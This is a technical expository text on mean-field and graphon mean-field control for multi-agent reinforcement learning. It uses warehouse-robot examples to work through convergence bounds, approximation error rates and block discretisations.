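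The guarantee requires the algorithm to solve the optimistic planning problem exactly, which is hard even when the dynamics are known. It also requires the plausible set to contain the true dynamics with high probability, which neural networks do not ensure by default. Gaussian processes, a statistical method that provides error bars, can ensure this under some conditions. But the known bounds on I for Gaussian processes apply to ordinary vectors, and Pásztor and colleagues leave the extension to distributions as an open problem.

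The factor Λ^(H−1) is also huge. In the experiment, a population starts in one corner of a four-room space and has to spread out evenly within 21 steps. Λ is at least 3 there, so the factor is at least 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Yet after 30 episodes the learned policy scored 77.86, against 78.26 for a policy optimised with known dynamics. Tabular Q-learning had not matched this after more than 10 million episodes, although it ran on a version of the problem with discrete states and actions.

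### What deep networks give up

Grids become impractical as the number of states grows. In a second example from Carmona and Laurière, a planner moves a population on a line of 11 positions towards a target distribution. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 would need 184,756 distributions and about 10²⁰ randomised rules, so they use the deep deterministic policy gradient method instead. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q(μ, h), and another, the actor, maps μ directly to a rule. The critic is trained on stored transitions, and the actor is trained to produce rules with better estimated values. After 3,000 training episodes, the population ended very close to the target without common noise and slightly further away with it.

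In the cybersecurity example, the same method followed the reference solution more closely than the tables did. But the networks used a shorter time step and allowed any switching intensity between 0 and 1, so the two results are not directly comparable.

The contraction argument no longer holds when a neural network replaces the kernel. A kernel only averages stored values, but a network also extrapolates, which can make errors grow. For example, suppose a model with one parameter w gives population A the value w and population B the value 2w. All rewards are zero, so both true values are zero, and the training data contain only moves from A to B. With a discount factor of 0.95, each update sets w to 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w, so any error nearly doubles. Target networks, which change the training targets only gradually, make this less likely in practice but do not restore the convergence proof.

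Carmona and Laurière describe convergence guarantees for deep reinforcement learning in mean-field problems as an active area of research. Recent work has widened the range of problems. *Actor-Critic Learning for Extended Mean Field Control with Deterministic Policies* (2026) treats continuous-time problems in which rewards and dynamics depend on the joint distribution of states and actions. It derives a policy gradient that accounts for how changes in the policy shift that distribution, and trains networks that take distributions as inputs. Its numerical tests cover flocking and the sale of assets in a crowded market.

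Stronger guarantees exist when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. The best action is then a linear function of the agent's state and the population's average state, so the planner has only two matrices to learn, one for an agent's deviation from the average and one for the average itself. Carmona and Laurière prove that policy gradient methods converge to the best pair of matrices under suitable conditions, even when the learner sees only simulated costs from a finite population.

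## How far is the mean-field limit from a system of n agents?

Random variation among robots in a warehouse averages out completely only when there are infinitely many of them. If each of n robots is at work with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the share at work has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7/n). This error halves when the number of robots quadruples, from 0.092 for 25 robots to 0.046 for 100, and it falls to 0.0046 for 10,000.

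Real robots are not independent, because each responds to a distribution that depends on all the others. But each robot contributes only 1/n to that distribution, so if the robots start out independent, any two stay almost independent when n is large, and the histogram stays close to the limit's deterministic path. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence. Carmona and Laurière put the typical error at order 1/√n, but the constant factor can be very large because errors build up over time.

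### How errors build up

In the earlier example that started with half the robots idle, the mean-field limit predicted that 24.5 per cent of them would be working after one step. With 100 robots, and each idle one trying to work with probability 0.2, the actual share working has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points around that prediction.

At the next step, the robots have new luck, but they also start from the wrong distribution. Let δₜ be the expected distance between the real histogram and the limit's distribution after t steps. Suppose one step can stretch a distance between two distributions by at most a factor L, and that luck adds at most C/√n. Then

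δₜ₊₁ ≤ L · δₜ + C/√n, and so δₜ ≤ (C/√n) · (1 + L + … + Lᵗ⁻¹).

If the average reward changes by at most ℓ times the change in the distribution, the error in the value is at most ℓ times the discounted sum of these distances:

ℓ · (C/√n) · γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

The sum is finite only if γL is below 1, which for γ = 0.95 means L must be below about 1.053. At this γ, the last factor is 79 for L = 0.8, 380 for L = 1 and 7,600 for L = 1.05.

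Under some rules, errors shrink by themselves. If every robot always tries to work, a share m at work leads to a share of 0.9 − 0.8m at the next step, because fewer attempts succeed when more robots are working. L is therefore 0.8. With 100 robots, the standard deviation of the share at work is 0.05 after one step and levels off at about 0.083.

### The approximation theorem

*Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, which introduced the kernel algorithm of the last section, proves a general version of this bound. Here the distance between two distributions is the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. The theorem assumes that:

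- no reward exceeds R in size, and rewards change by at most L_r times the change in the distributions of states and actions;
- transition probabilities change by at most L_P times that change;
- all agents follow the same rule, whose action probabilities change by at most L_Π times the change in the state distribution;
- γL < 1, where L = (2L_P + 1)(1 + L_Π).

For any such rule, the value for n agents then differs from the value in the limit by at most C/√n, where

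C = 2.36 · [ (R + 2L_r)(1 + L_Π)(L_P√|A| + 2√|S|) · γ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)) + L_r√|A|/(1 − γ) ].

The last line of the published proof omits the first factor (1 + L_Π), though an earlier line includes it. The square roots appear because histograms with more cells are noisier.

The bound also implies that, with n agents, the value of the limit's best rule is within 2C/√n of the value of the best n-agent rule, provided both rules satisfy the third assumption. The limit's best rule loses at most C/√n in value when moved to n agents, and the best n-agent rule can gain at most C/√n over its value in the limit.

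The condition γL < 1 adds a factor for the rule to the last section's stretching condition, which makes it even stricter. Even if robots had no effect on one another's movements, so that L_P = 0, a discount factor of 0.95 would require L_Π below 0.053. The rule's action probabilities could then shift by only about 5 percentage points between any two populations, so the planner could hardly respond to the distribution.

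The constant is also large. In a warehouse where all robots affect one another equally, L_P is 0.8 and L_r is 50, since a Lipschitz constant of 100 in total variation distance becomes 50 in the distance used here. With γ = 0.3 and a rule that ignores the other robots, L is 2.6 and the bound is about 2,960/√n. No value in this problem can exceed 20/(1 − 0.3) = 28.6, so the theorem gives no useful bound for warehouses with fewer than about 10,700 robots.

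### When γL is above 1

With a fixed number of steps T, the error still shrinks like 1/√n for any L, but the constant grows like Lᵀ. In the warehouse, where the other robots' actions don't matter, the worst-case L for a fixed rule is 1 + L_P = 1.8, so an error can grow by a factor of up to about 127,000 over 20 steps.

With an infinite horizon, the discounted sum diverges, but the true error cannot, because the total variation distance never exceeds 1. The bound Lᵗ/√n reaches 1 after about T = log √n / log L steps. Rewards after that point carry a weight of about γᵀ, which equals

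(1/√n)^η, with η = log(1/γ)/log L.

The error still vanishes as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.

Motte and Pham (2022), in *Quantitative propagation of chaos for mean field Markov decision process*, prove a bound of this form, with common noise and without restricting the policies. Each agent may use its own rule and respond to every other agent's luck. Their method compares Bellman operators instead of trajectories. If Tₙ is the operator for n agents and V is the limit's best value function, then

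‖Vₙ − V‖ ≤ ‖TₙVₙ − TₙV‖ + ‖TₙV − V‖ ≤ γ‖Vₙ − V‖ + e,

where e is the error from using the limit for a single step. So the total error is at most e/(1 − γ). The size of e depends on how sharply V responds to small changes in the distribution. Motte and Pham show that V changes by at most a constant times the η-th power of such a change, with 2K in place of L, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions. If V happens to be Lipschitz, as it can be even when γL > 1, the same argument gives an error of order 1/√n.

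The guaranteed exponent η can be very small. If any two different states or actions are at distance 1, then K is at least 1, because an idle robot always stays idle when it chooses idle and never does when it chooses work. With γ = 0.95, η is then at most 0.074, and halving the bound takes over 100 million times as many robots.

*Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026) uses the added structure of linear dynamics and quadratic costs to prove convergence with constants that do not depend on the time horizon.

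### Several classes of robots

Suppose the warehouse has 90 carriers and 10 lifters, with different rewards and transition rules. Mondal, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation of Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error for K classes with n₁, …, n_K agents. The bounds have the same √|S| and √|A| terms as before and need a similar condition on γ, but how they depend on the class sizes varies with what the robots respond to:

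| Rewards and transitions depend on | Size of the error | 90 carriers, 10 lifters |
|---|---|---|
| The share of the whole fleet in each class and state | (1/n) · Σ √nₖ | 0.13 |
| The distribution within each class | Σ 1/√nₖ | 0.42 |
| The distribution of the whole fleet, ignoring class | a · (1/n) · Σ √nₖ + b/√n | 0.13a + 0.10b |

Here a and b are constants. A fleet of 100 identical robots would give 0.10. The second case is worse because one broken lifter is 10 per cent of the lifters but only 1 per cent of the fleet.

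With a single class, the constant is somewhat smaller than in the theorem above, about 2,440 instead of 2,960 in the example with γ = 0.3. The final version of that theorem corrects an error that Mondal and colleagues found in an early version.

If every robot is its own class, the first expression equals 1 for any n, so the bound never shrinks. Mondal and colleagues conclude that a mean field may be a poor approximation when a population is too varied. *Non-Exchangeable Mean Field Markov Decision Processes with common noise* (Mekkaoui and Pham, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each agent a label and tracking the joint distribution of labels and states. Its bound extends Motte and Pham's with terms for how far the n-agent system's reward and transition functions are from those of the limit.

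### Acting on a forecast

Real robots would usually have to count one another at every step to follow the limit's best rule. But without common noise, each robot can compute the limit's path in advance. *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2022) has each agent use this forecast instead of the real histogram. In the example with 100 robots, each robot would use 24.5 per cent as the share at work after the first step, even if the true share was 21 per cent.

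They prove that this loses at most order (√|S| + √|A|)/√n compared with the best policy that sees the whole population, again among Lipschitz policies and for small enough γ. If agents respond only to one another's states, as in the warehouse, the √|A| term disappears. Their policy gradient method finds the rule using on the order of 1/ε³ samples, and the result is within ε plus the approximation error of the optimum.

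This helps to explain when agents lose little by acting without coordinating. If two robots each toss a coin to decide whether to go to work, often it is not the case that exactly one goes, but if 10,000 robots do the same, the share that goes is typically within half a percentage point of one half.

The forecast fails if a shock such as a power cut hits everyone, which the model rules out.

*Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations* (2026) studies agents that all influence one shared state, which each agent sees only through its own noisy observations. Over T steps, the optimal values for n agents and for infinitely many agents differ by at most a sum of terms Mₜ/√n, one for each step.

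### One influential robot, or one sharp threshold

All these bounds assume weak interaction, meaning that no single agent has much effect on the others. Suppose instead that one robot has a fifth of the total influence and the rest share the remainder equally. If each is at work with probability 0.3, the weighted share at work has a standard deviation of at least 0.2 × 0.458 = 0.092 however many robots there are, which is the standard deviation for a fleet of 25 equally weighted robots.

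The usual remedy is to treat the influential agent separately from the average. *ε-Nash Mean Field Game Theory for Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2012) models one major agent, whose influence persists as n grows, alongside many minor agents whose individual influence vanishes. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds major agents to cooperative learning, with a planner that observes their states and the distribution of the minor agents' states. This works for a few influential agents, but not for a network where each agent has its own neighbours.

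Sharp thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose every robot earns a bonus whenever at most 5 per cent of the fleet is at work. In the limit, a rule that sends each robot to work with probability 0.05 always earns the bonus. With 10,000 robots, the same rule sends more than 500 to work almost half the time, and adding robots does not help. A probability of 0.045 would earn the bonus about 99 per cent of the time. So the best value for n robots approaches the limit's, but the rule that is best in the limit can perform poorly even in a large fleet.

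*Zero-Sum Games between Large-Population Teams* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which the infinite team's performance relies on putting exactly 1/√3 of its members in one state. No finite team can do this because 1/√3 is irrational, and the performance does not carry over to finite teams.

Some results need less than Lipschitz continuity. *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also proves that, for populations without major agents, the limit's best policy becomes optimal as n grows if rewards and transitions are continuous. The policies must still be Lipschitz, and the result gives no convergence rate. *Continuous-time mean field Markov decision models* (2023) needs no Lipschitz assumptions for agents that move between finitely many states in continuous time.

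### Is 1/√n the best possible rate?

For Lipschitz rewards in general, no bound on the gap between the mean-field limit and a system of n agents can shrink faster than 1/√n. Suppose each agent's state is an independent fair coin toss at every step, whatever the agent does, and everyone's reward is −|m − ½|, where m is the share of heads. The reward is 0 in an infinite population, but it averages about −0.4/√n per step with n agents.

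This example depends on the kink in the reward. In the one-step warehouse, the average reward was the smooth function 10 + 10m − 100m², with an optimum of 10.25 at m = 0.05. If each of n robots goes to work with probability 0.05, deviations above and below the target cancel to first order, and the expected loss is 100 times the variance of m, or 4.75/n. With 400 robots, the loss is about 0.012.

In general, the convergence rate depends on whether the costs are convex. Cecchin's *Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (2020) proves a rate of 1/√n for finitely many states in continuous time without assuming convex costs. It also shows that the limit's best policy is within order 1/√n of optimal for n agents. According to *Approximately optimal distributed controls for high-dimensional stochastic systems with pairwise interaction* (2025), the optimal rate is 1/n when costs are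 convex and sufficiently smooth. In *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* (2023), Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues show that without convexity the rate is slower overall, but still 1/n near distributions where the limit's value function is smooth.

With continuous states, such as the positions of drones, the error also depends on the dimension d. Covering a d-dimensional space with n points leaves gaps of about n^(−1/d), so in three dimensions it takes eight times as many drones to halve the error. Munoz (2026), in *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control*, proves that n^(−1/d) is the optimal rate for d ≥ 3 when costs are Lipschitz in the distance agents would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other. In three dimensions, an earlier bound by Daudin, Delarue and Jackson gave only about n^(−2/15) and needed a further condition on the costs.

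The hard part is showing that n agents cannot do much better than the limit by coordinating in ways that an infinite population cannot. For each possible run of the n agents, Munoz constructs a path that an infinite population could follow at nearly the same cost.

In one dimension, coordination does help, because agents can correct for random fluctuations and stay more evenly spread than independent ones, although the objective penalizes this steering. Munoz shows that the best trade-off gives an error of about n^(−4/7), apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and that no better exponent is possible. For 10,000 agents, n^(−4/7) is about 0.005, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n.

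## How does a graphon describe agents that influence one another unequally?

The robots in the simulated warehouse stand at fixed points and respond only to others nearby, so a single histogram of the whole fleet doesn't describe any robot's surroundings. Having several classes of robots is a different problem. *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2025) separates two assumptions behind a mean field. Homogeneity means that all agents have the same rewards and dynamics, and anonymity means that each agent responds to the others only through their plain distribution. A fleet of carriers and lifters that all respond to the same overall histogram violates only homogeneity, while a grid of identical robots violates only anonymity.

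### Writing an agent's type into its state

The simplest way to handle different kinds of agent is to include each agent's type in its state. A robot's state becomes "carrier, idle" or "lifter, working", and its type never changes. All robots then share one reward function and one transition rule, both of which depend on the type. Anand and colleagues use this method for robots of different types.

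Distinguishing types makes the table larger. Suppose the 25 robots are 13 carriers and 12 lifters. Each carrier then faces 12 other carriers and 12 lifters, and each group of 12 has C(14, 2) = 91 possible histograms over three states. Together the two groups have 91² = 8,281 possible pairs of histograms, compared with 325 histograms when type doesn't matter. If all 25 robots had different types, there would be 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, which is the number of joint states of the other 24 robots.

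The type also doesn't specify which robots interact. Two carriers at opposite ends of the warehouse have the same type and see the same histogram, although they have different neighbours. To tell them apart, the model needs each robot's position and a rule that turns positions into weights.

### A function for the weights

Each agent has a fixed label between 0 and 1. With n agents, agent i usually has the label i/n. The graphon W is a symmetric function whose value W(x, y), also between 0 and 1, is the strength of interaction between agents with labels x and y. In *Graphon Mean-Field Control for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wei and colleagues (2022) also allow W(x, y) to be the probability that the two agents are linked.

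We can picture W as a shaded unit square, with white for 0 and black for 1. Three examples come up often:

- **Constant.** If W = p everywhere, the square is uniformly grey, and every agent affects every other equally. With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean field.
- **Two communities.** W is p if both labels lie on the same side of ½, and q otherwise. If p is larger than q, the picture has two dark squares along the diagonal x = y and two lighter ones beside it.
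- **Influence that decays with distance.** Anand and colleagues use W(x, y) = exp(−β|x − y|) for vehicles on a road. The picture is darkest along the diagonal and fades towards the two far corners. With β = 3, vehicles at 0.05 and 0.95 have a weight of 0.07. Hu and colleagues measure distance around a circle instead, which puts these two labels only 0.1 apart and would raise the weight to 0.74.

Anand and colleagues label warehouse robots with points in a square because a position on the floor has two coordinates. They set W to 1 for two robots within a given radius of each other and to 0 otherwise. The theory allows such labels, since *Graphons, cut norm and distance, couplings and rearrangements* (Janson, 2010) defines graphons with labels from any probability space.

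We can also turn any finite weighted graph of n agents into a graphon by dividing the unit square into n × n equal cells and filling cell (i, j) with the weight between agents i and j. The result, called a step graphon, is defined on the same square whether the network has 25 robots or 1,000, so we can compare networks of different sizes. In *What is a graphon?*, Glasscock (2016) draws the step graphon for four agents in a ring, each linked to the next, as a four-by-four chessboard.

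A graphon can give some agents more influence than others, but no single agent has much influence in a large population. No weight exceeds 1, so each agent's weight in an average over n agents is at most 1/n. A graphon can't represent the robot in the last section that kept a fifth of the total influence however large the fleet grew, because in the limit that robot would occupy a single label of zero width.

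### How far apart two graphons are

Researchers usually measure the distance between two graphons by the cut norm of their difference U:

The cut norm ‖U‖□ is the largest value of |∫ over x in S, y in T of U(x, y) dx dy| over all sets of labels S and T.

We pick two groups of agents, add up the difference in influence between them, and find the pair with the largest total.

Take the two-community graphon with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, and compare it with the constant ½. The difference is +0.4 on the two diagonal squares and −0.4 on the other two. Let s₁ and s₂ be the lengths of the parts of S below and above ½, and t₁ and t₂ the same for T. The integral is then

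0.4 · (s₁t₁ + s₂t₂ − s₁t₂ − s₂t₁) = 0.4 · (s₁ − s₂)(t₁ − t₂).

Neither bracket can exceed ½ in absolute value, and both equal ½ when S and T are the first community, so the cut norm is 0.4 × ¼ = 0.1. The L¹ distance, which is the average absolute difference, is 0.4. Some papers use a version of the cut norm that gives each agent a weight between −1 and 1 instead of putting it in or out of a group. That version gives 0.4 here. Janson shows that it is never more than four times the first version, so the choice doesn't affect which sequences converge.

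Random networks show why the L¹ distance is too strict. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each pair of agents has a link. The step graphon is then 0 or 1 everywhere, so it differs from the constant ½ by ½ at every point, and the L¹ distance is ½ for any n. But between any two large groups, about half the possible links exist. *The nonlinear heat equation on dense graphs and graph limits* (2013) notes that these networks converge to the constant in the cut norm. The difference would also hardly affect an agent that responds to a weighted average of many others.

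A picture can look grey and still be far from the constant ½ in cut norm. *Limits of randomly grown graph sequences* (2009) gives the example of a 100-by-100 chessboard, in which odd-numbered agents interact only with even-numbered ones. If S is the set of odd-numbered agents and T the set of even-numbered ones, the picture differs from ½ by ½ on S × T, which covers a quarter of the square. The cut norm of the difference is therefore at least 0.125, however fine the board. Renumbering the agents so that the odd ones come first turns the picture into a two-by-two chessboard.

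Glasscock defines the cut distance between two graphons as the smallest cut norm of their difference over all renumberings. Hu and colleagues keep the labels fixed because each label in their problem has its own policy. Their limit therefore requires a sensible numbering. For example, a sequence of finer and finer chessboard patterns has no limit in the cut norm.

### What one agent feels

An agent's neighbourhood distribution is the distribution of the other agents' states, with each of the others weighted by its influence on that agent. Suppose robots 1 to 4 stand in a row. Robots next to each other have a weight of 0.8, robots two places apart 0.4, and the two at the ends 0.2. Robots 1 and 3 are idle, robot 2 is working and robot 4 is in transit.

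Robot 1 gives a weight of 0.8 to working, 0.4 to idle and 0.2 to in transit. Dividing by the total of 1.4 gives 57, 29 and 14 per cent, whereas an unweighted histogram of the other three robots would give a third each. The same calculation for all four robots gives:

| Robot | Own state | Idle | In transit | Working | Total weight ÷ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Idle | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
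| 2 | Working | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Idle | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 4 | In transit | 0.71 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Anand and colleagues normalise the weights in this way, but Hu and colleagues only divide by n. For robot 1, dividing by n gives 0.20 working, 0.10 idle and 0.05 in transit. These add up to 0.35, so they are not a probability distribution.

Normalising the weights changes the model. If robot 1 tries to work, its chance of success is 0.9 − 0.8m, where m is the share of working robots, weighted by their influence on robot 1. That chance is 0.44 with normalised weights and 0.74 without. If the weights are not normalised, other agents have less total influence on an agent with weak ties. Normalising keeps only the relative weights, so every constant graphon gives the ordinary mean field, whatever its value p.

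Normalising also breaks the symmetry. Robot 2 makes up 57 per cent of robot 1's neighbourhood, but robot 1 makes up only 40 per cent of robot 2's. Normalising fails for an agent with no neighbours, so Anand and colleagues assume that every label has a positive total weight.

### The graphon control problem

Hu and colleagues define a control problem for infinitely many cooperating agents. Its state is a family μ of distributions, one for each label, where μˣ(s) is the probability that the agent with label x is in state s. The planner's action is a family h of rules, also one for each label. The agent with label x feels

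μ^(x,W) = ∫ W(x, y) μʸ dy.

This formula averages the probabilities of the agents' states rather than the states themselves. Laurière explains that if each agent in a continuum has an independent random state, the states generally vary too irregularly across agents to integrate. Using probabilities still approximates large networks well, because the randomness in individual states averages out.

The average reward and the next distribution at label x are

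r̂(μ, h) = ∫ Σ over s and a of μˣ(s) · hˣ(a | s) · r(s, a, μ^(x,W)) dx,

Φˣ(μ, h)(s′) = Σ over s and a of μˣ(s) · hˣ(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ^(x,W)),

and the Bellman equation has the same form as in mean-field control:

Q(μ, h) = r̂(μ, h) + γ · max over h′ of Q(Φ(μ, h), h′).

Suppose the warehouse has two halls, each with half the labels. The weight is 1 within a hall and 0.2 between halls. In hall A half the robots are working and half are idle, in hall B all are idle, and every robot tries to work. The weighted working share is ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 for robots in hall A and ½ × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 for those in hall B. Their attempts succeed with probability 0.70 in hall A and 0.86 in hall B. At the next step, 70 per cent of hall A and 86 per cent of hall B are working, and the rest are in transit. The average reward is 4 in hall A and 5 in hall B, so r̂ is 4.5.

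Hu and colleagues define the problem with a single family of rules that stays the same for all time, but the Bellman equation lets the planner pick a new family at every step, which can do better. Suppose instead that hall A is busy at first and then empties, that attempts to start work in hall B always fail while hall A is busy, and that every attempt carries a penalty. A planner who can change the rules keeps hall B idle for the first step and then sends its robots to work. A fixed family gives an idle robot in hall B the same instruction at both steps, so the robots there are either penalized for attempts that must fail or start late, if at all.

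### Adding the label to the state

Hu and colleagues also rewrite the problem as ordinary mean-field control. The agent's state becomes the pair (s, x), where the label x never changes. The population is then a single joint distribution of states and labels, with labels always spread evenly over [0, 1]. The graphon becomes part of the reward and transition functions, which use the agent's label to compute the population's influence on it. This uses the type device again, with a continuum of types and a graphon that specifies how they affect one another.

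Mekkaoui and Pham prove that the two versions have the same optimal value, even with common noise, and that the same policy is optimal for both. This policy depends on the agent's own label and state and on the whole joint distribution, and it may randomise.

Results for ordinary mean-field control can therefore carry over to graphons, but they may require more smoothness than the problem needs. For example, Mekkaoui and Pham assume that rewards and transitions change gradually with the label, but in a two-community graphon both can jump at label ½. Laurière notes that treating the label separately from the state can avoid such requirements.

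### Why the planner needs the whole family

In an ordinary mean field, the current distribution and the rule determine the next distribution, but in a graphon model an agent's neighbourhood distribution is not enough to determine its next one, because the agent's neighbours have different neighbourhoods.

Suppose three halls, A, B and C, stand in a row, and the influence weights are normalised. Robots in A are influenced only by those in B, while robots in B are influenced equally by those in A and C. All the robots in A and B are idle, and those in B now try to work. If C is also idle, 90 per cent of them succeed. If everyone in C is working, the working share in B's neighbourhood is one half, and only 50 per cent succeed. Robots in A have the same neighbourhood in both cases now, but at the next step either 90 or 50 per cent of that neighbourhood is working.

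The dependence on the whole family of distributions also complicates the mathematics in continuous time. *Probabilistic Analysis of Graphon Mean Field Control* (2025) notes that the optimality conditions for control, unlike those for graphon games, involve derivatives with respect to this family.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, give conditions under which the average reward does not depend on the network. The first is that the influence each agent receives and the influence it exerts both add up to one, so the neighbourhood distributions average to the population distribution. The second is that each agent's reward is linear in its neighbourhood distribution, apart from a term for its own state and action. They conclude that ordinary mean-field control then approximates the networked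 system with an error of order 1/√n.

But the cancellation applies only to the rewards, not the transitions. Suppose two halls of equal size don't interact, and every robot in hall A is working while every robot in hall B is idle. Working robots try to keep working, and idle ones stay idle. In hall A only 10 per cent succeed, so 5 per cent of the fleet is working at the next step. Under a single mean field, each robot would feel a working share of one half, and the prediction would be 25 per cent. If each working robot earns a reward of 1, this gap persists however many robots there are, so the conclusion cannot hold for every such network and starting state.

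Tracking the whole family of distributions takes a lot of computation. On a grid with spacing 0.1, one distribution over three states has 66 possible values, so two halls have 66² = 4,356 possible combinations and ten halls have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸. If influence varies continuously with the label, the family contains infinitely many distributions, so a learner has to group nearby labels into blocks and treat the agents in each block as identical.

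## How close is the graphon limit to a finite network?

The graphon control problem has infinitely many agents, while a real warehouse has 25 robots connected by one particular network. Applying the limiting solution to the warehouse therefore introduces two errors, both of which Hu and colleagues bound. The first, which also occurs with uniform interaction, arises because randomness no longer fully averages out. The second arises because the network differs from the graphon.

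### The theorem

In their finite system, each of n agents sees only its own state and follows its own rule, which stays the same over time. The influence of agent j on agent i is either a weight Wₙ(i/n, j/n) or a link that exists with that probability. A family of rules from the limit becomes a plan for n agents by giving agent i the rule for label i/n. The theorem assumes that:

- the step graphons Wₙ converge to a graphon W in cut norm, and W changes by at most L_W times the change in the labels, apart from jumps at a few labels;
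- no reward exceeds R in size, and rewards change by at most L_r times the change in what an agent feels;
- transition probabilities change by at most L_P times that change;
- the rules for two labels differ by at most L_Π times the distance between the labels.

Under these assumptions, the best value for n agents converges to the value of the graphon problem. It converges at the rate 1/√n if the networks converge to W at that rate, but the theorem gives no rate if they converge more slowly. The best family of rules for the graphon problem, if one exists, comes within any chosen ε of the best value for n agents once n is large enough.

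### Where the proof uses each assumption

The proof fixes a family of policies and compares each agent with the graphon labels it represents. The key step bounds the error in the influence each agent receives from its neighbors, averaged over all agents.

The cut norm is the right distance for this step because it bounds the error for every possible pattern of states, so the proof doesn't depend on which pattern occurs. Suppose we replace the last section's two-community graphon, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, by the constant ½, and call the communities hall A and hall B. If everyone in hall A is working and everyone in hall B is idle, robots are exposed to a working share of 0.45 in A and 0.05 in B, but the constant graphon gives 0.25 in both. The average error is 0.2 for the working share and 0.2 for the idle share. Their total, 0.4, equals the distance between the two graphons in the version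 of the cut norm that uses test functions with values from −1 to 1.

Let gₙ be this distance between Wₙ and W, and let eₜ be the average distance between an agent's state probabilities and those of its label after t steps. The argument then amounts to

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L_P) · eₜ + L_P · (C/√n + gₙ) + L_Π/n.

The C/√n term comes from random variation, and L_P converts errors in the influence on agents into errors in their state transitions. The last term appears because agent i uses the rule for label i/n in place of the rules for the whole interval of labels around it. R and L_r convert the errors in states and influence into errors in reward, which are then summed with discounting over time.

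The condition on W is used to bound the luck term, for which Hu and colleagues cite a theorem by Cui and Koeppl on graphon games. It also helps bound gₙ. If the weights are W(i/n, j/n) and W has no jumps, gₙ is at most L_W/n, so the luck term dominates the error.

Random links add another error. Suppose 30 of 100 robots are working and each link exists with probability ½. The number of a robot's working neighbors, divided by 100, averages 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.027 due to the random links. Hu and colleagues bound this error by √(8 ln 2 · |S|)/√n. Their argument treats the links as independent of the states, which is true if the network is redrawn at every step. If the network is drawn once and then stays fixed, the states come to depend on it. The error is still of order 1/√n, because a random network is within order 1/√n of its graphon in cut norm, and the cut norm bounds the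 error for every pattern of states at once.

### Two missing conditions

The errors eₜ can grow by a factor of 1 + L_P at each step, so their discounted sum is of order 1/√n only if γ(1 + L_P) < 1. The theorem omits this condition, although the paper's later results include it. Without it, the value still converges, but the proof gives only a slower rate, as it did for uniform interaction. In the warehouse, L_P is 1.6 when the weights are not normalised, so γ would have to be below 0.385.

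The fourth assumption causes a deeper problem because it restricts the limit but not the n agents. Suppose robots can dock, docked robots never leave, and everyone's reward is −|m − ½|, where m is the docked share. With n robots, half can dock at once while the others never do, so m stays at ½. In the limit, the rules must change gradually from label to label, so some labels dock with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Robots with those labels keep docking, so m cannot stay at ½. The gap between the n-robot value and the limit value therefore does not shrink to zero as n grows.

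The proof goes wrong when it turns the n agents' plan into a family of rules that jumps from one agent's interval to the next, which the assumption forbids. The theorem holds if the n agents must also use rules that change gradually with the label. In the docking example, letting the limit's rules jump at label ½ would also close the gap.

### Cutting the labels into blocks

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem to finitely many distributions by dividing the labels into M equal blocks of identical agents. The state becomes M distributions and the action M rules, and block m feels

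(1/M) · Σ W(m/M, m′/M) · μ^(m′), summed over all blocks m′.

The value error is at most a constant divided by M, if γ(1 + L_P) < 1. The distance between the blocks' distributions and the true ones after t steps is at most

((1 + L_P)ᵗ − 1)/L_P · (L_Π + 2L_P·L_W + L_W)/M.

The published formula omits the division by L_P, which makes it too small when L_P is below 1.

More blocks reduce this error but make learning harder. The learner needs M(|S| − 1) numbers to describe the population and M|S|(|A| − 1) to describe the rules. For the warehouse with ten blocks, these counts are 20 and 60. A finite fleet also has an error of order 1/√n that adding blocks cannot remove. Ignoring constants, there is therefore little benefit in using more than about √n blocks, which is ten for 100 robots.

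The constants can be large, though. For the warehouse with γ = 0.3, the same rule for every label and the road graphon exp(−3|x − y|), the bound is about 3,800/M. No value exceeds 28.6, so the bound is informative only for more than about 130 blocks.

Approximating a graphon with blocks adds no error when the graphon is constant on each pair of blocks. A constant graphon needs one block, and a two-community graphon needs two.

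### The 2022 experiments

Hu and colleagues trained the block version with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps. They then gave each agent the policy of the nearest block. No theorem guarantees that this training finds the best policies.

The experiments used two environments. In the first, agents are healthy or infected and choose whether to keep their distance. A healthy agent that mixes with others is infected with probability 0.8 times the infected share of its neighborhood, and infected agents recover with probability 0.3. The penalty per step is 2 for being infected, 0.3 for keeping distance, and 0.5 for mixing with others while infected. Episodes last 50 steps. In the second environment, agents repair malware damage over 10 steps.

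With ten blocks and between 10 and 100 agents, the average reward over 1,000 simulations approached the block version's value as agents were added. They also compared the method on 40 agents with independent DQN and independent PPO, in which each agent learns on its own, and with QMIX, which trains a joint value function that it builds from individual ones. The infection scores, rounded to one decimal place, were:

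| Graphon | Blocks | Block control | QMIX | Independent DQN | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.8 | 2 | −15.4 | −20.5 | −17.6 | −20.6 |
| | 5 | −15.7 | −16.9 | −16.2 | −20.4 |
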